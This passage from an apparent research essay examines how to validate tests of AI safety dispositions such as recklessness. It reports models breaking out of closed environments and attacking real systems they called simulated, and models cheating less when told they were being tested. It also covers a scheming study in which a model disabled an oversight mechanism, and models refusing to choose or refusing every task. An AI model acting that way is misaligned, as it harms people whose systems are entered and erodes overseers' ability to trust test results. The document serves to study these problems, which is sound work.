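Realistic tests don't always rank models the same way either. Anthropic built three simulations after its incidents. The first used hacking exercises, and the second used ordinary coding tasks that a model could finish only by testing or crossing the boundary of a closed environment. The third recreated an attack by another company's models, but it can't rank Anthropic's eight production models because none of them carried out the attack. Mythos 5 did badly on both the hacking and coding tests. But Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary most often (70%) and took severely harmful actions in only 27% of the hacking runs, while Mythos 5.1 had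 a 0% rate of trying to cross the boundary and a 33% rate of severely harmful actions. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between these two tests is zero. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but if two elaborate simulations of similar misconduct rank models so differently, a card game is unlikely to predict both.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief or suspicion that it is being tested. In the hacking exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. But when they asked it afterwards, it identified the purpose at least partly in 45% of answers. The newer Claude models showed much higher awareness.

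A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during its own audits, it found signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

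*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures part of that effect by giving models a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task is part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The comparison uses a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but it shows that two models can respond very differently to the same information.

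A model may behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects an alignment test, and worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nobody seems to be at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore treat these as separate sources of error. The low rates of the newer Claude models could reflect better dispositions or a greater awareness of being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate might overstate how often it would do the same with real targets.

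However, testers can't disregard misconduct just because a model identifies its setting as a simulation. Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated while attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for such statements in the company's internal use of its models, and they recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output identifies it as one.

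Evaluation awareness also differs from recognising a published task. A tester can counter recognition by changing the payoffs, but a model can suspect that even an unpublished task is a test if the situation looks contrived. A model choosing among four treasure chests, for example, has good reason to think it is playing a game, so its choices are weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the consequences were real.

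More realistic scenarios may help, and researchers can measure whether models recognise a test as well as how they behave in it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They also analysed whether the models could tell tests from real use.

### Lessons from research on ape language

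Even a realistic test can mislead if researchers interpret the results too generously. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes this criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Such anecdotes persuaded many researchers that apes could combine words as people do. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had shared their hopes, then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long, but it just repeated a request for an orange. Nim may simply have learned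 that producing many signs brought food sooner.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that too readily attributes mental states to models. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then let it discover that it could do so by disabling an oversight mechanism. A model that disables the mechanism may be following that instruction rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the risk of scheming, but they argue that such methods can't support strong claims in either direction. The same objection applies to calling a low net score "recklessness" before ruling out slow learning.

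The 2026 investigations avoid some of these weaknesses. The incidents occurred in tests of hacking skill that were not designed to provoke misconduct, and the follow-up experiments compared edited and unedited situations over many runs. The resulting claims were also narrower. Anthropic concluded that each model in its four incidents had worked alone on its assigned task without trying to hide what it did, which is recklessness rather than scheming. Unlike the question of whether Nim had language, the harm to the people whose systems the models entered does not depend on what caused the behaviour.

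Predicting the next incident does depend on it, so the criticism still applies there. Both investigations relied heavily on models' written reasoning and used other language models to grade it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so these methods may become less dependable. Järviniemi and colleagues attribute Mythos 5's behaviour to "motivated reasoning", partly because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. But Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. That habit would produce equally one-sided arguments. A scenario in which the model could finish its task only if its surroundings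 were real would help distinguish the two explanations. Motivated reasoning should then lead the model to conclude that its surroundings are real, while the habit would still lead it to conclude that they are simulated.

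## Criteria for validating a test of a safety disposition

Many of the weaknesses in these tests were foreseeable. For instance, simple arithmetic would have shown that a large stake in the Cambridge Gambling Task can't prove a liking for risk. Researchers have proposed standards that would catch such problems before anyone interprets a score, but most of these standards concern what AI systems can do rather than what they tend to do.

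### Existing proposals

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, with a team of 29 experts. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The review's eight recommendations, each with a checklist, are to define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination (test questions that appear in training data), use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity.

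The warning about reused material applies to clinical tasks. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. The Iowa group designed the decks in its gambling task for players who have to remember past results, so a model that can reread every result faces a different task.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim instead of the test. If an AI system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, which a tester could check directly. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, because such reasoning can't be observed directly and involves far more than competition problems. The wider the gap between the measurement and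 the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. The paper treats validation as a repeated process that no single checklist can complete.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applied this framework to 19 studies of properties that could lead to a loss of human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters judged whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would generalise to real use. No study received the top rating for generalisation.

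In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) draws on Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a nomological network, a map of how a construct should relate to other constructs and to observable behaviour. The tester draws the map first, designs a test for each narrow task on it, and checks whether scores across many models correlate as the map predicts. If they don't, either the map or the tests need revision. A map for recklessness might predict that reckless agents skip backups more often but are no worse at arithmetic.

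*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) combines evidence about the meaning of scores with the standards that psychologists apply to experiments on cause and effect. More ambitious claims need more evidence. A researcher who uses a language model to label texts may need to show only that the labels are accurate and reliable, while one who claims that a model simulates anxiety also needs evidence of construct validity and controlled experiments. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) turns this framework into six practical stages.

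### Where the proposals disagree

Freiesleben relies mainly on correlations across models. Voudouris and colleagues want testers to hold one system fixed and vary its situation, and they object to methods in which a system's score depends on the other systems in the sample. Experiments on one system are often more practical, because few models are independent of one another. But they can't show whether a test ranks different systems correctly, so a tester who wants to compare models needs both kinds of evidence.

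The proposals also differ on where the theory should come from. Freiesleben would begin with well-tested theories of human abilities, partly because readers will understand words such as "reasoning" in their human sense anyway. Lin would first adapt the construct to language models, keeping its role in the theory but allowing for differences in how people and models work. The human meaning of recklessness seems a good place to start, because it concerns what an agent does to others more than what the agent feels.

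Sources also disagree about criterion validity. Salaudeen and colleagues include it, but Uuk and colleagues left it out because no accepted standard exists for the properties they studied. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies methods from a branch of economics that compares how much people say they value things with what they actually pay. A model has nothing at stake, so the paper treats criterion validity for models as an open question. A test of recklessness is easier to validate than a test of stated values, because testers can use harmful conduct in realistic simulations and incident records as the standard.

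### Nine criteria

The following criteria adapt these proposals to dispositions that matter for safety, but they are not an accepted standard. For each one, the tester should decide what would count as failure before collecting data. Freiesleben notes that when scores conflict with a theory, the conflict alone doesn't show whether the test or the theory is wrong. A tester who defines failure after seeing the data can therefore always blame the test and keep the construct.

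#### 1. State the construct and the decision

A definition of recklessness should let two people read the same transcript and usually agree on whether it applies. For a software agent, it might be "taking an action that could seriously harm others when the likely gain does not justify the risk". The tester should also specify the model, the harness and the decision the score will inform, such as whether the agent may run commands without human approval. The claim that the test is valid for this purpose fails if trained readers often disagree about which transcripts count as reckless, or if no possible score would change the decision.

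The decision also determines which scores are good. More of an ability generally helps, but a system can be too cautious as well as too bold. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore model the chance of success on a task with a curve that rises and then falls:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity, and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success drops off outside the range, and A scales the peak to 1. If a test of recklessness sets no limit on caution, an agent that refuses every task gets the best score. This can matter in practice, since Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose between gambles.

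#### 2. List rival strategies that earn the same score

Before running the test, the tester should work out how players without the trait would score, including those who maximise expected value, choose at random, always take the same option or refuse to play. The claim fails if any of them scores in the reckless range and nothing else in the record distinguishes that player from a reckless one.

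Mikaelson and colleagues found that many of the newest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, treated each scenario as a purely numerical problem and were surprisingly insensitive to what was at stake, including legal constraints. A "risk-neutral" score could therefore reflect either a considered attitude to risk or just a habit of calculating. They also point out that a player who takes a small sure payment may dislike risk or may have no use for a larger sum.

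The design of the questions can rule out some rival explanations for a result. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion. Each question has one option that serves the stated goal, one that expresses the propensity, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. A model that chooses at random will often pick the third option, which a model with a strong propensity should rarely pick.

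#### 3. Show the capability to do the task

A tester needs separate evidence that the model understands the rules, can work out the consequences of its options, and can answer in the required format. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such skills on their own and allowing retries when the format is difficult. The claim that a "reckless" score reflects a disposition fails if the score largely disappears once the tester supplies the missing information or a better record of past results.

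Another approach is to make the task easy. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used simple questions so that errors would reflect propensities more than ability. A third approach is to exclude weak models. Fish and colleagues kept 29 of 54 models, using lenient cut-offs because no accepted standard exists.

A safety decision still has to cover the models that researchers exclude. The tester should record these models' dispositions as unknown, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions can also cause harm.

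#### 4. Control for recognition and evaluation awareness

To control for task recognition, the tester can keep some versions of the test unpublished and include some in which the familiar answer is wrong, such as a version of the Iowa Gambling Task in which the profitable decks also have the larger wins. The claim fails if a model keeps giving the familiar answer when it no longer fits the results.

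To control for evaluation awareness, a tester should measure the disposition at several levels of awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about being evaluated reduced it. The validity claim fails if the score changes enough between levels to alter the decision, because nobody can then tell which score applies to real use.

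#### 5. Show that the score moves with the construct

If a test measures recklessness, making an agent more reckless should change its score, and an irrelevant change should not. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push 12 models towards seven levels of risk aversion. The measured level correlated with the intended one at .90 to .99 in 11 of the models, and at .41 in the other, a small Qwen model.

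If a model's score changes when it is told to be cautious, that is useful evidence that the score can register a difference, but the model may only be following orders. The tester should also change the situation without mentioning risk. For instance, the tester could increase the possible harm, which should make an agent less willing to act. *Validity Without Ground Truth* recommends tests of this kind because they require only a prediction about what should change the response, not a correct answer.

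A test of recklessness fails if an irrelevant change to the task shifts the score about as much as a large increase in possible harm does. Lin describes a study in which one such change, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", reversed many of the moral preferences that models expressed. A test also fails if the score follows some simpler feature of the answer. In the Columbia Card Task, for example, Kocielnik and colleagues found that pushing a model towards large quantities increased its apparent risk-taking.

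#### 6. Show reliability across prompts and harnesses

The tester should repeat the same prompt, try equivalent wordings, and run the model in each harness that the claim covers. Mikaelson and colleagues did the first two with a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and a 50% chance of 20. They asked about each amount 50 times and used 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences that should not have affected the choice.

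The main measure was the sure payment at which a model stopped preferring the gamble. Swapping the order of the options moved this point by 0.95 tokens for Claude Opus 5, and asking about all the amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46 tokens. Neither change moved it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Larger figures mean more variation, so these results contradict the paper's text, which calls Opus 5 the more stable model.

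Consistent answers may still be invalid. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute newer models' growing stability to their greater use of expected value, and a calculation gives the same result however the tester words the question. A claim that a model has a disposition fails on reliability if equivalent prompts put the model on different sides of the decision threshold. If the model crosses the threshold only when the harness changes, the tester can still make a separate claim about each harness.

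#### 7. Show agreement across methods and separation from other constructs

Scores on a test of recklessness should correlate with scores on a second recklessness test that uses a very different method, such as rating agents' actions in simulated work. They should correlate much less with measures of general ability, verbosity or readiness to refuse. The tester should write down this expected pattern before seeing the results. The claim that the test measures recklessness fails if its scores correlate more strongly with any of those other measures than with the second recklessness test.

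Writing questions about one trait doesn't ensure that they measure only that trait. Romero and colleagues designed each set of questions to be sensitive to a single propensity. One language model wrote the questions, and another judged which levels of the propensity would lead to the right answer. The second model's range was within one level of the intended range at both ends for 83% of questions and matched it exactly for 31%. But the model rated each set only for its intended propensity, so this check can't show whether the questions about risk aversion also measure conscientiousness. Romero and colleagues state that the check does not estimate any AI system's propensity.

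#### 8. Predict realistic behaviour in new models

The tester should use the score to predict how models that were not used to design the test behave in realistic work. At least some of these models should come from other developers. The predictions should be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as guessing from the developer's name or the model's general ability. The claim of validity fails if adding the score to those guesses does not make them more accurate.

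Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer a partial example. They trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, using ratings of the abilities each question required, and then added ratings for three propensities. They measured accuracy as the chance that the classifier would rank a question the model got right above one it got wrong. On question sets the classifier had not seen, the added ratings raised this chance by 1.9 percentage points on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On familiar sets, the gain was 0.15 points.

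This is a small but encouraging result on unfamiliar questions. However, the outcome was correct answers on exams and similar tests, so it doesn't establish that propensity scores predict harmful conduct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider it an open empirical question whether a model's answers generalise to its behaviour as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict behaviour in settings that matter for safety.

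#### 9. Repeat the work for new generations

A test can measure different things in different generations of models. Mikaelson and colleagues gave the token gamble to several generations of OpenAI models. The average switch point for full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that maximises expected value and accepts a sure 10 would score 9.5. The gamble used to measure caution, but it now mostly measures whether a model can calculate.

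The tester should at least repeat the checks on capability, recognition and reliability and retest some of the predictions for each new generation of models. The old evidence no longer supports the claim if nearly all the new models get the same score, or if the score stops predicting their conduct.

### How many models are enough?

Criteria 7 and 8 depend on correlations across models, and small samples make these very uncertain. A standard method first converts the correlation r into a quantity z, whose uncertainty is easier to calculate:

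z = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n independent models, the 95% interval for z is z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3). Converting its two ends back gives an interval for the correlation, which is roughly the range of true correlations compatible with the data.

If a test of recklessness correlates at 0.8 with harmful conduct across six models, the number Sun and colleagues studied, Fisher's z is 1.10 and its 95% margin is 1.96 / √3, or 1.13. The interval for z runs from −0.03 to 2.23. This corresponds to a correlation between about −0.03 and 0.98, so the test might predict conduct almost perfectly or not at all.

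Suppose the correlation is only 0.4 but comes from 29 models, the number in the main analysis by Fish and colleagues. Then z is 0.42 and the margin is 0.38, so the interval for the correlation is about 0.04 to 0.67. This lower correlation is better evidence that a relationship exists, though the relationship could still be too weak to be useful.

| Observed correlation | Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
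| 0.8 | 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 29 | 0.04 to 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 12 | −0.23 to 0.79 |

The last row illustrates how 29 related models might provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, in which case the interval would include zero. With a correlation of 0.4, a tester needs at least 25 independent models to exclude zero.

Running each model more often does not make up for testing only a few models. Sun and colleagues ran each of their six models 100 times per task, which makes each model's average more precise but still leaves only six models to compare. Lin warns against treating such repeated answers as independent observations, and notes that the usual statistical corrections for related data become unreliable when there are few groups. Fish's sample also has few groups if models are grouped by company, because its 29 models came from only six companies.

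This is another reason to value experiments that change one feature of a model's situation. A tester can randomly assign hundreds of runs of the same model to different conditions, and the number of companies does not limit what the tester can learn from them about that model.

### Applying the criteria to the Iowa Gambling Task

The table applies the nine criteria to a hypothetical claim that a low Iowa net score shows that a language model is reckless.

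| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Construct and decision | Failed | The claim defines neither recklessness nor a use for the score, and the game can't harm anyone else. |
| 2. Rival strategies | Failed | Random choice, a fixed routine, avoiding frequent penalties and slow reversal can all produce a low score. |
| 3. Capability | Failed | Some low-scoring models did not respond to results, and others improved with a better form of memory. |
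| 4. Recognition and awareness | Untested | Researchers changed labels and amounts, but the main studies did not reverse the familiar pattern of payoffs. |
| 5. Movement with the construct | Failed | GPT-4o mostly chose the good decks even when Li and colleagues told it to play a risk-taker. |
| 6. Reliability | Failed | Qwen3-4B had a negative score in one harness and a positive score in another. |
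| 7. Agreement and separation | Untested | Scores agree poorly with other risk tasks in people, but five models are too few to settle the question for AI. |
| 8. Realistic prediction | Untested | The main studies of models playing the game did not measure their conduct as agents. |
| 9. New generations | Untested | Newer models have replaced all five in the study by Li and colleagues, and nobody has established what the score means in their successors. |

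The claim meets none of the criteria. Some failures would be easy to fix. A tester could write a definition in an afternoon and restrict the claim to one harness. The failure to rule out rival strategies is more serious because it comes from the decks. Further testing with the same net score would not distinguish a player who likes risk from one who has not learned which decks lose.

A narrower claim, that a model in a particular harness can learn from noisy results, is easier to support. A net score that starts near zero and rises steadily, with new payoffs and shuffled labels, is good evidence for it. This claim is about capability and is much closer to what the game records. Lin recommends renaming a construct when the evidence doesn't support its original label, and "learning which decks pay" would be more accurate here than "prudence".

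### Is prediction enough?

A tester might not care what a score means as long as it predicts harm. Insisting on first establishing what the test measures could even delay a useful warning. If agents that score badly on a seemingly unrelated test later break into other people's systems, a company should take notice even if no one can explain the connection.

This objection is sound for a narrow purpose. Salaudeen and colleagues allow claims about directly measurable outcomes, which need less evidence than claims about constructs. A company could say that a score predicts unauthorised access by its own agents in a particular harness, without mentioning recklessness. It would then not have to show that the score agrees with other tests of recklessness, but it would still need the checks on reliability, awareness and prediction in new models.

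A score that predicts harm in one setting may fail when a company relies on it in a new one. Fish and colleagues' survey of risk attitudes predicted which advice the models preferred, but almost entirely because of differences between the companies that developed them. Such a score might work well until a new company enters the market or an existing one changes its training. Knowing why a score predicts harm helps a tester judge when it will stop doing so.

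Salaudeen and colleagues warn that developers who train a model to improve its score may end up "teaching to the test". If the score tracked harm only because both depended on something else, the training could improve the score and leave the harm unchanged, so a developer who wants to reduce the harm has to know its cause.

### Do human constructs exist in models?

A second objection is that a language model may have no recklessness to measure. Lin discusses a strict theory of validity by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues. In this theory, a test is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. Anxiety in people, for example, presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm. Researchers have not shown that language models have either, so a model's statement that it worries about the future may not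 refer to anything.

Freiesleben replies that a construct can be useful without being a thing inside the model. On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relationships, and people may use the term if those relationships hold. Research on models' internals has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours, so requiring an identified mechanism for every construct would rule out most talk of what models can do.

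We don't have to settle this dispute for recklessness. As Voudouris and colleagues use the term, a disposition must have some cause in the system and its situation, but the tester doesn't have to know the mechanism. An agent can therefore be reckless in this sense without feeling a thrill.

The objection does succeed against stronger claims, such as the view that a single internal appetite for risk controls both a model's choices and its self-descriptions. Steering experiments in small models count against this view. If different signs of recklessness also fail to occur together across situations, testers should replace the broad construct with narrower ones, such as "continues after losing permission" or "does not check whether a target is real", and test each one separately.

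The objection also limits comparisons with people. Before calling a model more reckless than the average person, a tester has to show measurement invariance, meaning that equal scores indicate equal recklessness in people and models. Otherwise a difference in scores may come from how each handles the questions. A developer deciding whether to release an agent can often avoid this problem by estimating how much harm the agent is likely to cause, which doesn't require a comparison with people.

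### Is full validation too slow?

Developers may release a new model before researchers have finished validating a test on the old one. Uuk and colleagues reviewed only systems available up to mid-2025 and judged situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge of itself and its circumstances, to be "weakly implausible". By the time their review appeared in October 2026, some newer models often considered that they might be in a test.

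Testers can check most of the criteria quickly. The first two need little more than careful thought and some arithmetic. Much of the work on capability, recognition, sensitivity and reliability can be automated, because testers can run a model thousands of times with no fatigue or memory carrying over between sessions. Agreement across methods and realistic prediction take longer to check, but a tester who finds a fatal problem in the first two criteria can stop before starting on them.

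The amount of evidence needed should also depend on the decision. A poorly validated test can still justify looking more closely at a model that does badly, since a false alarm usually leads only to extra investigation. But a good score on the same test does not justify removing safeguards, because a mistake there could harm people. Uuk and colleagues similarly hold that weak evidence about loss of control should prompt a search for better evidence, not dismissal of the risk.

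Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to test some properties under fully realistic conditions, because the test itself could cause harm. If so, criterion 8 would remain partly unmet for the most dangerous behaviour, however long the work continued. Developers would have to rely more on restricting what an agent can reach and on stopping it quickly, since those safeguards depend less on measuring its disposition correctly.
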